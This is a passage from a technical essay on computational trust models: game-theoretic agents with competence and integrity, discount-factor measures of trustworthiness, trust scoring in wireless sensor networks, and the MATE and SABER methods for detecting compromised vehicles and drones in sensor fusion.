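| 0.8 | 0.8 | Tit for tat won easily, and the two strategies that used their own γ survived in low numbers |

The size of the temptations probably explains the difference between the first two results. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier has to exceed 9 before an agent gains by defecting, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds. At γ = 0.8 it has to exceed 4, which happens about once in 55 rounds, so the calculating agents could cheat when it benefited them, while tit for tat never defected first. An agent that knows when honesty is no longer in its interest can use that knowledge to protect itself, but also to exploit its partners.

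In the third experiment, one intended action in five failed, so an agent that meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. Smith and desJardins blamed the poor results of their own strategies on their built-in assumption that a player who suffers one defection will defect for the rest of the game. A calculation with average stakes shows the effect of this assumption. With perfect competence and γ = 0.8, cooperating throughout is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. With competence of 0.8 on both sides, at least one player defects by accident in 36% of rounds, which ends cooperation under the assumption. Cooperating is then worth about 10.3 and defecting once about 10.4, so an agent that expects an accident to end cooperation soon gains slightly more by defecting. Tit for tat avoids this problem because it resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does.

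This model represents competence and integrity as separate numbers, but a drop in competence can make dishonesty worthwhile. UMBC ebiquity's *A Model For Trust And Reputation* (November 2005) announced a thesis proposal from desJardins's group that added forgiveness and forgetfulness to the components of trust.

Other researchers use the same division in *Analysis of Channel Uncertainty in Trusted Wireless Services via Repeated Interactions* (2024). They model a wireless provider and its client, who would not do business if they could meet only once. The model represents the provider's willingness by the chance of another round and its competence by the chance that the radio channel fails.

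### Learning what kind of partner it is

In these experiments the agents received the true values of competence and γ, so the results show the value of knowing them but not how an agent could learn them. Smith and desJardins (2009) addressed that problem in *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents*, which uses "commitment" in place of their earlier term "integrity". Their agent uses the Harsanyi transformation, which replaces uncertainty about what a partner wants with uncertainty about which of several types it belongs to. The agent holds competing hypotheses about its partner and evaluates them during the game.

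Varying the stakes helps an agent tell whether a partner's false reports come from incompetence or a lack of integrity. In a hypothetical example, a clumsy but committed partner sends a false report 20% of the time whatever the stakes, while a skilled but impatient partner does so 2% of the time when little is at stake and 98% of the time when lying would benefit it.

1. The agent starts by considering the two equally likely.
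2. The partner sends nine correct reports on minor matters. The clumsy partner would manage this 13% of the time and the skilled one 83% of the time, so the probability that the partner is skilled but impatient rises to 86%.
3. The next report is false. If it concerned a minor matter, the probability falls to 38%, and the agent should suspect poor equipment. If much was at stake, the probability rises to 97%.

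The same false report is thus evidence of incompetence in one round and of dishonesty in another. The toll company example needed two roads for this comparison, but here one partner is enough because the stakes change from round to round.

Smith and desJardins tested the learning agent in a prisoner's dilemma with variable payoffs. It played successfully against opponents that included fixed strategies, classic strategies and other learning agents.

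The method has two weak points. A learner can choose only among the hypotheses its designer supplied, so it will match a partner of any other type to the nearest one. The learner also reasons about its partner only to a limited depth. Hazard and Singh note that Smith and desJardins's model finds an upper limit for a partner's discount factor by assuming that agents reason only one step into each other's thinking.

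A more recent test gives some reason for caution about inferring types. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) compares several ways of estimating trust in 25-round matches against 47 opponents. An agent that used Bayes' rule to decide whether its opponent was a cooperator, a reciprocator or a defector earned an average of 53.6 points per match. An agent that just kept a running score of its opponent's behaviour earned 61.4, and agents that used witness reports earned 63.3. The differences between these three averages were not statistically significant, but the Bayesian agent's results varied much more from one opponent to the next. Babashov and Gini think it gave too much weight to early noise and fell into cycles of retaliation.

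Their experiment does not refute Smith and desJardins's method, since none of the three types described an opponent's competence. Their payoffs also differ. Each player loses 1 point if both defect, while a player that cooperates with a defector gets 0. Defecting against a defector is therefore a mistake, so the game is closer to "chicken" than to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Patience as a measure of trustworthiness

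Hazard and Singh go further and argue that the discount factor *is* trustworthiness, at least in commerce. They reason that a shop that serves local residents is likely to sell better goods than one that serves tourists, because it needs its customers to return. They call one agent more trustworthy than another if it would give up more to keep the same commitment. They assume that agents' trustworthiness is fairly stable, that one agent's gains and losses can be compared with another's and added up, and that an agent keeps a commitment only when doing so maximises its own utility. Under these assumptions they prove that any single-number measure of trustworthiness is equivalent to a discount factor.

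The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, that every agent keeps its word only for gain. This rules out honesty on principle and leaves patience as almost the only thing that could distinguish one agent from another. The theorem applies to self-interested traders, but it gives no reason to think that all sources are like them.

For traders, the theory has an advantage over counting good and bad outcomes. Hazard and Singh object that methods such as TRAVOS do not consider whether an agent that reliably delivered one item can also be trusted with an order for a million. In their example, a buyer has always received good office supplies from a seller. The profits on such items are small, so this record might show only that the seller's discount factor is above 0.9, which may not be enough to guarantee an honest deal on an expensive office chair. The same reasoning fits the toll company.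 It can be equally patient in its dealings over the distant road and the free road next to its own, but it lies about the free road because a lie earns more there.

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when many people are watching. Consider a seller who could raise the profit on a sale by 50% by passing off a poor item as a good one, and whose buyers never return once they hear of a fraud. Hazard and Singh's formula is

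extra profit as a share of honest profit < (number of buyers who would hear) × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

If only one buyer would find out about cheating, an honest sale shows that the seller's discount factor exceeds 1/3. If ten buyers share what they learn, it shows only that the discount factor exceeds about 0.05, because even a very impatient seller would be honest. Reputation systems therefore make sellers more honest but make each honest sale weaker evidence of the seller's patience.

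Software agents may not respond to the prospect of future dealings as the theory predicts. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had language models play a repeated trust game and varied the chance of another round from 0.70 to 0.95. Cooperation was close to its highest at 0.925, when a game lasts 13.3 rounds on average. Longer games than that helped some models and hurt others. The expected length of a relationship is therefore a poor predictor of integrity in such agents.

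### Incentives and honesty

An interest in future dealings can make a source honest, but the two come apart in several cases.

A patient agent may lie if it does not expect anyone to find out. The partner with a discount factor of 0.7 risks losing 4.67 to gain 2, so it will lie if the chance of discovery is below 43%. With a discount factor of 0.95 it risks losing 38, but it will still lie if the chance is below about 5%. Hazard and Singh concede that a thief can have a high discount factor, and that no objective trust system could distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that does so only when observed, if the second agent judges correctly when it is being observed. This is a serious limit for road reports, which agents can seldom check.

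A liar that can return under a new name also escapes most of the punishment. A society can respond by putting newcomers on probation. Suppose a new agent gets 1 per round during probation and 3 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.7, the partner loses only 1.4 from one round of probation, so it gains by telling a lie worth 2, changing its name and starting again. Two rounds raise the loss to 2.38, which is enough to deter that lie. But the loss never exceeds 4.67, however long the probation lasts, so a lie worth 6 is still profitable. Honest newcomers also receive less during probation. Hazard and Singh suggest starting with a pessimistic estimate of unknown agents, and accept that it then takes longer to recognise a good one.

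Some sources are honest on principle, but the 2005 model can represent them only as agents with γ = 1, the value Smith and desJardins gave to "always cooperate" and tit for tat. This value predicts their behaviour well enough while dealings continue, but a very patient self-interested agent would look almost the same. The two differ when dealings are about to end. A firm that closes on Friday has no reputation to protect on Thursday, so a truster should stop relying on its reports if its honesty rested on incentives. If the firm is honest on principle, its last reports are as reliable as its earlier ones. Many sensors are never in a repeated game. A town that installs roadside cameras gains nothing from passing vans and loses nothing if they ignore the cameras, so a truster that looked only for an incentive would find no reason to believe an honest public sensor.

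The hijacked sensor is the opposite case. Its attacker does not want future dealings with the vans, and is willing to give up the sensor once it has served its purpose. In principle the model can cover this with a large enough number in the table. If the attacker values one van in the tree at 10,000, he will lie unless his discount factor is above 0.9998. But the truster has to supply the attacker's valuation, because Hazard and Singh's method requires each agent to model the other's valuations. A buyer can do this for a seller of office chairs by estimating the seller's costs and prices, but an attacker's aims are usually unknown until he has acted on them.

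## Trust between nodes in wireless sensor networks

A wireless sensor network is a collection of small battery-powered devices, called nodes, that take measurements and send them to one another by radio. *Survey of Trust Models in Different Network Domains* (Momani and Challa, 2010) mentions networks on an active volcano, among redwood trees and on bridges. One owner usually runs all the nodes, so they do not compete for payoffs as Smith and desJardins's agents do. The owner worries instead about nodes that break down or that an attacker has captured.

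Besides taking measurements, nodes relay each other's messages, because their radios have a short range. Some nodes, called aggregators, also merge several readings into one result, which saves the energy of sending each reading. *Trustworthy Sensor Networks* (Ganeriwal and Srivastava, 2004) gives an example in which three nodes detect a car. Nodes A and B send their readings to C, which works out the car's position and sends it to the user through four more nodes.

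An attacker who captures A can make it report the car in the wrong place, which can corrupt C's result. If he captures a relay, he can make it discard the result. If he captures C, he can make it hide the car or report a false position, and the user never sees the original readings.

### Why valid keys are not enough

Encryption and authentication codes do not stop an attacker who has a node's keys. Nodes are left unattended, and Ganeriwal and Srivastava expect them to be too cheap to resist tampering, so an attacker can steal one and extract its keys. The attacker can then impersonate the node completely, as Zhang, Yu and Ning (2005) point out, and send the network any false information.

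An attacker may not even need a network's cryptographic keys to corrupt its data. Ganeriwal and Srivastava describe one who puts a heat source among temperature sensors, which distorts their readings much as a photograph hung in front of a roadside camera falsifies its images.

Ordinary faults, such as mud on a temperature sensor, produce the same symptoms as attacks. Ganeriwal and Srivastava propose treating the two alike, since both do equal harm to the network. A brief radio fault adds a few bad events to a node's long record and soon stops mattering, while a permanent fault gets the node excluded, as an attack does.

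Treating faulty and compromised nodes alike is sensible when a node only has to decide whether to use the next reading. It is wasteful afterwards, because a node with a muddy sensor may still relay messages perfectly, whereas a captured node is dangerous in every job. The owner also needs to know whether to clean the sensor or replace the keys, but Aljumaily and colleagues' oilfield simulation showed that this is still hard to tell.

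Ganeriwal and Srivastava rule out selfishness as another cause of bad behaviour. A selfish node might refuse to relay messages to save its battery, but they argue that this would never happen in a sensor network, where only the survival of the whole network matters. *Bayesian Methods for Modelling and Management of Trust in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Momani, 2008) nevertheless uses a selfish node as an example. Ganeriwal and Srivastava have the better argument when the network has one owner, because a node that saves its battery this way is running either a badly written program or an attacker's. If several owners shared the relays, each would have a reason to save its own batteries.

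### Watching the neighbours

Ganeriwal and Srivastava's framework, RFSN, makes each node keep a score for every neighbour it deals with.

1. A program called a watchdog observes each neighbour and classes its actions as cooperative or uncooperative. One module can listen for whether the neighbour forwards a message, while others check whether its readings and merged results are consistent.
2. The node records the counts as a Beta curve, the method that TRAVOS also uses.
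3. The mean of the curve is the node's trust in that neighbour.
4. The node cooperates with the neighbour if the trust exceeds a threshold.

The scheme suits small devices because most nodes stay in one place and deal with the same few neighbours. The scores may not settle if nodes move quickly (Alqhatani and Mostafa, 2018, *Trust Modeling in Wireless Sensor Networks*). Watching neighbours also uses battery power, because a node has to keep its radio on to hear messages meant for others.

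The threshold can vary with the application. Ganeriwal and Srivastava suggest a lower one for finding the highest temperature in a room than for detecting intruders. A wrong temperature may well do less harm than a missed intruder, but a maximum is unusually easy to falsify. If 24 nodes report 20 degrees and one captured node reports 90, the maximum is 90, while the average rises only to 22.8.

A node can learn faster by asking its neighbours for their counts. Suppose a node has recorded *g* good and *h* bad dealings with a neighbour, and this neighbour reports *a* good and *b* bad dealings with a third node. Momani gives the RFSN rule for how many good dealings to add to the record of the third node:

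added good dealings = 2*ga* ÷ [(*h* + 2)(*a* + *b* + 2) + 2*g*]

For bad dealings, *b* replaces *a* in the numerator. If the neighbour's record is 18 good dealings and no bad ones, its report of 100 good dealings counts as 15. If its record is 18 good and 18 bad, the same report counts as about 1.7. Exaggerating has little effect because the total added cannot exceed 2*g* ÷ (*h* + 2), which is 18 for the neighbour with the clean record.

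The rule uses the counts *g* and *h*, which describe how well the neighbour relays and measures, to decide how far to believe its opinions of other nodes. This is a weakness, because a captured node could relay and measure perfectly while giving false opinions. Momani and Challa describe a model by Wang and Vassileva, designed for file-sharing and similar networks, that avoids this problem by scoring an agent's service and its recommendations separately.

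RFSN's trust score combines competence and integrity because the watchdog records what a neighbour did, not why. RFSN also puts lost messages and false readings into the same two counts.

### Trust in messages and trust in data

Momani distinguishes trust in a node's relaying, which he calls "communication trust", from trust in its readings, which he calls "data trust". The earlier paper *Modelling Trust in Wireless Sensor Networks from the Sensor Reliability Prospective*, by Momani, Challa and Aboura, defined trust as "the node's belief in the competence and the reliability of another node", where reliability includes reporting data truthfully.

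Communication trust uses the Beta score, because a neighbour either forwards a message or does not. A temperature reading can be wrong by any amount, so data trust needs another rule:

1. The truster subtracts its own reading from the neighbour's and treats the difference as the neighbour's error.
2. It averages the errors over the *k* reports it has received so far. Call the average *y*.
3. It combines *y* with a starting assumption that the neighbour's long-run error is probably near zero. If *s* is the spread of that assumption and *t* the normal noise in one comparison, the estimated error is (*ky*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + *k*/*t*²), with a variance of 1 ÷ (1/*s*² + *k*/*t*²).
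4. Data trust is the probability, under a normal curve with this mean and variance, that the long-run error is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

If the tolerance and the noise are both 1 degree, setting *s* to 1.48 degrees makes data trust start at 0.5. After ten reports, data trust is above 0.99 if the average error is 0.2 degrees, about 0.08 if it is 1.5 degrees, and practically zero if it is 3 degrees.

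The rule has a serious gap, because the designer fixes the noise in advance and assumes it is the same for every node. A neighbour that reads 5 degrees too high half the time and 5 degrees too low the other half has an average error of zero, so its data trust after ten reports is above 0.99. An attacker could report a fire as normal weather and later cancel the error by reporting normal weather as a fire. A truster could close the gap by estimating the spread of each neighbour's errors as well as their average.

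The truster's own reading can also be an unreliable standard for judging other nodes. In one of Momani's simulations, which followed four nodes in a network of 15, the truster itself was faulty. Its direct trust in two good neighbours fell to zero, and its trust in them recovered only when it included their opinions of each other. It also lost trust in a third neighbour, which had no other node to vouch for it. The rule also treats real differences as errors, for example when a fire starts beside one node and its correct reading differs sharply from its neighbours' readings.

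In *RBATMWSN*, Momani, Aboura and Challa (2007) correct second-hand opinions of data for the neighbour's own bias, so the truster can use a biased opinion instead of discarding it. If a neighbour reports that a node reads 2 degrees high, and the neighbour itself reads 1 degree low by the truster's standard, the truster calculates that the node reads 1 degree high by that standard.

The weighting is more doubtful. An opinion's weight is proportional to *T* ÷ (1 − *T*), where *T* is the truster's trust in the neighbour giving it. If a designer sets the scale so that an opinion with *T* = 0.5 counts as much as one first-hand reading, an opinion with *T* = 0.9 counts as nine readings and one with *T* = 0.99 as 99. If an attacker captures a neighbour after years of good service, that neighbour's opinions could therefore outweigh almost all of the truster's own observations. RFSN's upper limit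 on second-hand evidence is safer.

It is tempting to equate communication trust with integrity and data trust with competence, but each score covers failures of both:

| | Relaying messages | Reporting data |
|---|---|---|
| Competence fails | A weak battery cuts the radio's range | Mud covers the sensor |
| Integrity fails | A captured node discards its neighbours' messages | A captured node reports the car in the wrong place |

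Momani's example of a battlefield node belongs in the bottom right cell. The node relays every message faithfully but does not report intruders, because they are on its side.

Momani simulated a node that relayed messages but failed to report its data. Communication trust in it rose towards 1, while data trust fell towards zero. When the nodes reported data but did not relay messages, the reverse happened. These results confirm that the two scores distinguish relaying from reporting, as Momani intended. But the data rule works by comparing readings, so data trust in a node that sends none should stay at its starting value. To penalise missing readings, a truster has to count them separately.

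Momani then multiplied the two probability curves to get one total score. A node with high trust in one respect and low trust in the other ended up near the starting value of 0.5, which he considered reasonable. But a perfect relay that sends false data gets about the same total as a new node with no record, even though the network should use the relay for messages, ignore its readings and test the new node. The curves also cover different quantities, a probability of success and an error in degrees. Keeping both scores and using the one that fits the job is simpler and preserves the information that the total hides.

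### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*Sociopsychological trust model for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rathore and Badarla, 2016) applies Mayer and colleagues' three judgements, which come from the study of people, to nodes. According to Alqhatani and Mostafa, the model computes trust in each node from its ability, benevolence and integrity, and the network then removes nodes with low trust.

Three components should give a fuller diagnosis than a single count if each measures something different. Ability applies naturally to a node, since a sensor can be accurate or inaccurate. Benevolence is harder to identify. The nearest equivalent may be a node using its own battery power to relay other nodes' messages, but relaying is required in a network with one owner, and the radio may fail to do it for purely technical reasons.

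Rathore and Badarla write that nodes can behave "fraudulently", mostly because of hardware and software faults. Under the two-part definition, those faults are failures of competence, even if a model counts them under integrity. If a software fault lowered a node's integrity score, the owner would look for an attacker rather than a fault.

### Checking the node that merges the readings

An aggregator has far more influence than an ordinary node. To raise an average over 25 nodes by 1 degree, a captured sensor has to report a reading 25 degrees too high, which its neighbours may notice. A captured aggregator can add 1 degree to the result.

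RFSN addresses this by having the nodes that supply readings judge the aggregator too. In the example with the car, A and B would come to distrust C and choose another node to merge their readings. A can't determine from its own reading alone whether C invented a position or used a better reading from B. A has to overhear B's report, repeat C's calculation and compare the results, which uses energy.

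Nodes could save energy by checking an aggregator's results in randomly chosen rounds. A neighbour that repeats the calculation in one round out of ten has a 10% chance of catching a single false result. Five neighbours that choose their rounds independently have a 41% chance. Even with one neighbour checking, an aggregator that sends false results in 22 rounds has a 90% chance of being caught. Random checks therefore work well against a persistent fault or repeated cheating, but an attacker who needs only one false result will often succeed.

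Each group of nodes has a head that collects its readings. Momani, Challa and Aboura propose that these heads score one another, as ordinary nodes do, and send the scores to a base station with more computing power. The base station compares the scores with the data each head reports, and can then exclude a bad head without relying on the nodes below it.

This design was partly a response to a scheme that gave one trust score to a whole group. A shared score saves memory, but a captured group head damages the reputation of every node in its group, and a captured ordinary node benefits from the good record of the others.

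### Attacks on the scores

Once nodes act on trust scores, an attacker can manipulate the scores, for example by alternating between good and bad behaviour. If the threshold is 0.7 and a captured node sends three accurate reports for every false one, its Beta score approaches 0.75 and its neighbours keep using it indefinitely.

A designer can count each failure three times, in line with Huhns and Buell's observation that trust is quick to lose. The alternating node's score then approaches 0.5, and its neighbours exclude it. An honest node that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.75 and stays in, but one that is wrong 15% of the time scores 0.65 and is also excluded. RFSN gives recent behaviour more weight, which exposes a change sooner. But a short memory also lets a node regain trust sooner. If its neighbours store only its last ten actions, it can restore a perfect record with ten good ones.

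A captured node can also slander honest nodes by spreading bad reports about them. RFSN prevents this by letting nodes share only good reports. As a result, a node that discovers a fault cannot warn its neighbours, and each has to discover it for itself. Alqhatani and Mostafa point out that the rule also leaves captured nodes free to praise each other. A truster can instead ignore any opinion too far from its own score, but this doesn't help a newcomer, which has no score yet.

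Momani concluded that his weighting resists slander, because a faulty node in one simulation did not damage its good neighbour's score. But that node was sending wrong readings, so the truster already distrusted it. If a node sent accurate readings but false opinions about other nodes, its data trust would be high and the truster would give its slander a lot of weight.

Colluding nodes can also outvote honest ones. Momani's system assumes that most nodes in a neighbourhood are reliable, and he admits that when one node disagrees with two others, either side could be at fault. The assumption is much safer for faults than for attacks. If each of five neighbours independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance of a faulty majority is less than 1%. But an attacker can choose which nodes to capture, and needs only three of those five, or 0.3% of a 1,000-node network.

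An attacker may need only one device, because one node can pretend to be several. Alqhatani and Mostafa describe a test for this that assumes each device has one radio. The tester gives every neighbour its own channel, tells them all to transmit and listens on a channel chosen at random. Suppose the tester seems to have ten neighbours, but four of them are really one device. That device can transmit on only one of its four channels at a time, so the tester has a 30% chance of finding a silent channel in each round and a 97% chance of finding at least one in ten rounds.

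Zhang and colleagues observed that most defences tolerate false information without finding out which node introduced it, so the captured node stays in the network. They proposed a general framework for identifying such nodes. Accusations between nodes can reveal a captured node even when captured nodes collude. Suppose the owner is confident that an attacker has captured at most two nodes, and three nodes accuse a fourth. If the fourth were honest, all three accusers would have to be captured, which contradicts the limit of two, so the fourth must be captured. This argument assumes that honest nodes never accuse one another, but a little mud on an honest node's sensor can lead three honest neighbours to accuse it.

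## Combining sensor data from vehicles and roadside units

A temperature node reports one number at a time, whereas a car or a roadside unit (a sensor on a pole with a computer and a radio) reports a list of objects, such as vans and cyclists, each with a position, a speed and a size. Merging these lists is useful because no single viewpoint covers a busy junction. For example, a lorry may hide a cyclist from one car while a camera on the opposite corner can see her clearly.

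The Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* merges such lists when some of the sources may be deliberately sending false data. It adopted the "mixture" definition of trust.

### The setting and the attacks

In MATE, vehicles and roadside units detect and track objects with their own sensors and send the results to a central computer, the aggregator, which combines them into one shared picture. The attacker is an insider who controls one or more of these agents and holds their valid keys. He can invent an object, hide a real one or shift one to the wrong place.

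An attacker doesn't need to falsify much data. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a self-driving car turning left across traffic with a partly blocked view. When they kept deleting one oncoming vehicle from the car's perception data, the two collided.

Ordinary tracking software has one built-in defence, a score for each object that rises when an agent detects it and falls when an agent that should have detected it does not. An attacker can defeat this by sending detections that fit an invented object's path perfectly, because a perfect fit raises the score most. With typical settings, one attacker against three honest agents can get an invented object accepted in as few as six frames (rounds of sensor data).

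MATE scores the agents as well as the objects. An agent earns trust when its information obeys physical laws and agrees with that of other trusted agents. The physical test can be applied to one agent's data alone. For example, a car reported to move 30 metres in a tenth of a second would be travelling at 300 metres per second, which is implausible. But an invented car that moves at a normal speed passes this test, so MATE has to rely mostly on agreement between agents.

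### How MATE turns reports into trust

MATE keeps one Beta curve for each agent and one for each object. Trust in an object is confidence that it exists and that its estimated position and motion are consistent. A curve starts flat, at (1, 1), unless the designer has prior information. For each frame, the aggregator then works through six steps:

1. It moves every curve part of the way back towards uncertainty, because an agent that was sound a minute ago may not be sound now.
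2. It estimates each agent's field of view by tracing rays out from the agent's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, until they hit something.
3. It matches the objects that each agent reports to the objects in the shared picture. A missing object counts against an agent only if it lay within that agent's field of view.
4. It turns each match or mismatch into a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The value says how far the comparison favours trust, and the confidence says how much the comparison should count.
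5. It updates the curves for the objects, using its current trust in the agents. Then it updates the curves for the agents, using its new trust in the objects.
6. It fuses the reports, giving more weight to the agents it trusts more.

The pairs in step 4 are called pseudomeasurements because no instrument measures trust directly. If the aggregator is nearly sure that a van exists, an agent that reports it gets a high value, and an agent that had it in view but did not report it gets a low one. If the aggregator is unsure, reporting or omitting the van is weak evidence about an agent's trustworthiness.

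Step 5 alternates between updating the two kinds of trust because they depend on each other. An object is credible if trusted agents report it, and an agent is trustworthy if it reports credible objects. Computing all the values jointly would be very hard, so MATE holds one set fixed while it updates the other. The idea comes from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that samples from a complicated joint distribution one part at a time.

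The update itself is only addition. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, which adapts the method to drones, write it as

added to α = c × v

added to β = b × c × (1 − v)

where v is the value, c the confidence and b a penalty factor. The factor is 1 unless v falls below a threshold, and then the designer can set it higher. This gives the method the asymmetry that Huhns and Buell described, in which trust is lost faster than it is gained.

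Suppose a roadside unit starts at (α, β) = (1, 1) and receives ten full confirmations at a confidence of 0.8. Its curve moves to (9, 1), with a mean of 0.90. Two full contradictions at the same confidence then add 1.6 to β, which lowers the mean to about 0.78. If negative evidence counts five times as much, they add 8 instead, the curve becomes (9, 9) and the mean drops to its starting value of 0.50.

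The drift in step 1 is more gradual. If each frame moves a curve a tenth of the way back to (1, 1), the unit at (9, 1) moves to (8.2, 1) after one frame, and its mean falls from 0.90 to 0.89. After twenty frames with no new evidence, the mean would be about 0.66.

In step 6, the drone version uses the mean trust in each agent as its weight, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three equally precise agents place a car at 10, 10 and 16 metres from a junction. A plain average gives 12 metres. If trust in the three is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average is 10.3 metres.

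Because the weights are scaled, three agents with trust of 0.1 each get the same weights as three with 0.9 each, and the fused position is identical. Hallyburton and Pajic add a separate measure of confidence in the result, but base it on the spread of the trust curves, which is the same for (9, 1) and (1, 9). An operator would have to look at the trust scores to notice that all the agents had low trust.

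### Deciding what an agent could have seen

Without step 2, a car behind a bus would lose trust for failing to report objects the bus hides. This is less of a problem for drones, because a camera pointing straight down rarely has anything in the way.

Attackers can also target the field-of-view estimate itself. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025), Hallyburton, Pajic and colleagues tested two ways of computing it from LiDAR data, ray tracing and drawing an outline around the measured points. They let the attacker add at most 150 false points to a scan, well below what earlier attacks had achieved, and found both methods broadly vulnerable to simple attacks. If an attacker makes a wall seem to stand in front of a compromised car, the car's failure to report objects behind that wall looks legitimate.

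Liu and colleagues leave false claims of a blocked view out of their threat model, reasoning that an agent that makes one withholds information but supplies nothing false. By the standard of integrity used earlier, though, a source that has committed to report and pretends it could not see has still failed, and the oncoming car is still missing from the combined data.

### What the tests measured

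The tests of MATE used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic physics and sensors. Fusion weighted by trust removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had caused in one case study and 76% in another.

The other main result is an accuracy near 90% in judging which agents were compromised. This figure measures how close the mean trust in each agent comes to its ideal value, which is 1 for an honest agent and 0 for a compromised one, so it is not the share of attackers caught. An honest agent with a trust of 0.9 scores 90%, and so does an attacker with a trust of 0.1. If the average covers all agents, a program that trusted every agent completely would also score 90% in a network where one agent in ten was compromised.

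MATE's tests base the ideal values on each agent's F1 score, a measure of tracking quality that is high only when an agent reports most of the real objects and few false ones. A frozen camera would score badly and so count as untrustworthy. In the drone tests, Hallyburton and Pajic instead counted the agents they had attacked as untrustworthy and all others as trustworthy. If the method gave a low score to a frozen camera that nobody had attacked, the drone tests would therefore treat that score as a mistake, although it would be correct by MATE's standard.

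MATE's formal definition supports the first standard, since it depends only on whether information matches the world. The definition mentions competence and integrity, but the system never estimates them separately, and could not do so from a record of accuracy. Hallyburton and Pajic reasonably defend their method by contrasting it with classical fault tolerance, which excludes any agent that departs from the consensus. They point out that honest drones do this constantly because of noise, blocked views and worn sensors. A score that falls and recovers can handle all of these without a diagnosis. That is enough for fusing the next frame but not for choosing a repair.

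In the drone tests, fifty simulated drones flew over a town, each tracking objects on the ground with a downward camera. They sent each other positions and tracks instead of video, which took under 35 kilobits per second, compared with nearly 500 megabits per second for raw high-definition images. In a case study with 25 of the drones, the attack began adding false objects after 1.5 seconds. The share of reported objects that were real dropped at once, with or without trust estimation, but with trust estimation it then returned to its level before the attack.

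Accuracy rose steadily as the number of active drones increased from 10 to 50. It fell as the attacker took over more of them, from 10% to 80%, although fusion with trust still did better than fusion without it. Some of the damage was unavoidable because the attacker placed false objects at random across each drone's field of view, including areas where no other drone could provide data to contradict them.

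### One false object among many true ones

Liu and colleagues at the University of Arizona gave MATE a harder test, in which the attacker reports almost everything correctly and lies about one object. They used scenes with three to five agents from OPV2V, a public simulated dataset of connected vehicles, and ran 341 cases of hidden objects and 347 of invented ones. All agents reported honestly for ten frames, then the attacker lied for ten. They flagged an agent when its trust fell below a fixed threshold, which was 0.8 for MATE and 0.1 for their own method, SABER. The table gives the results when agents share lists of objects and the attacker falsifies one entry.

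| Method | Hidden object: attackers flagged | Hidden object: honest agents flagged | Invented object: attackers flagged | Invented object: honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 97% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| MATE, penalty for negative evidence × 4 | 99.8% | 31% | 36% | 32% |
| SABER | 90% | 3% | 100% | 6% |

MATE was very good at detecting agents that hid something but almost useless against those that invented something. It also flagged more than a fifth of the agents before any attack began.

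One problem is that all of an agent's reports feed a single score. Suppose an agent tracks 20 objects and lies about one in every frame. Ignoring drift, its trust settles near 19/20, or 0.95. If each contradiction counts five times, its trust settles near 19/24, or 0.79, just under the threshold. But with 100 objects in view, the same weighting gives 99/104, or 0.95, so a lie is easier to hide in heavy traffic. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the ratio of true to false reports stays the same.

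As with sensor nodes, a heavier penalty for contradictions also lowers the trust scores of honest agents. If each contradiction counts five times as much as an agreement, an honest agent must match the shared picture in more than 95% of comparisons to keep its score above 0.8, which is difficult with real detectors.

Invented objects add a second problem because a new object has no history. The aggregator starts out unsure whether the object exists, and the attacker's own reports raise the object's trust. The object then looks half credible even though the honest agents don't report it, so the attacker is penalized only slightly.

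SABER keeps MATE's scores as a first tier and adds a second for suspicious pairs of one agent and one object. Suppose honest agents miss a visible object in 5% of frames, and the designer wants to detect a miss rate of 50%. A running total for each pair goes up by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.05) for each miss and down by 0.64 for each sighting, but never below zero. If the trigger is 9, four misses in a row activate the second tier, while the effect of a single miss fades after four sightings. The second tier gives the pair its own Beta distribution and compares the agent's reports only with those of other agents. The agent's trust can then be no higher than its lowest score for any such pair, however accurate its reports about other objects are.

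Excluding the suspect's own reports from the evidence used to judge it made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues included them, detection of hidden objects fell from 90% to under 6%, and detection of invented objects fell from 100% to zero. Some of this reflects a shift in the scale of the scores. But after they chose a new threshold for each version, the one that included the suspect's reports still raised more false alarms.

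The test setup may explain some of MATE's poor results. Liu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, chose the thresholds and cleared the trust scores before each 30-frame window, so MATE couldn't build up a long record. But the thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because MATE gives a randomly chosen attacker who invented an object lower trust than a randomly chosen honest agent only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. That rises to 62% when the attack lasts 20 frames.

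SABER does poorly against brief attacks. When attackers kept up an invented object for only five frames, SABER flagged 1% of them and MATE flagged 20%. Switching from one object to another also spreads the evidence too thinly for any one pair to look suspicious.

SABER's second tier is relevant to the two-part definition because it assumes that honest errors differ from attacks. Liu and colleagues found that most errors by honest detectors concerned objects more than 50 metres away and lasted only briefly. An attacker who wants a crash has to lie about something close, for long enough to affect the driving. So the first tier resembles a score for competence, and the second is closer to a score for integrity than anything in MATE. The resemblance is loose, because mud on one corner of a lens also hides nearby objects for a long time. A low score for a pair is a good reason to investigate an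 agent, but only weak evidence that it lied.

### Agreement with trusted agents

MATE assigns more trust to agents that agree with trusted agents. This circular method can settle on the wrong trust values, as it did when the frozen and hijacked roadside sensors outvoted the working one and gained trust while it lost trust.

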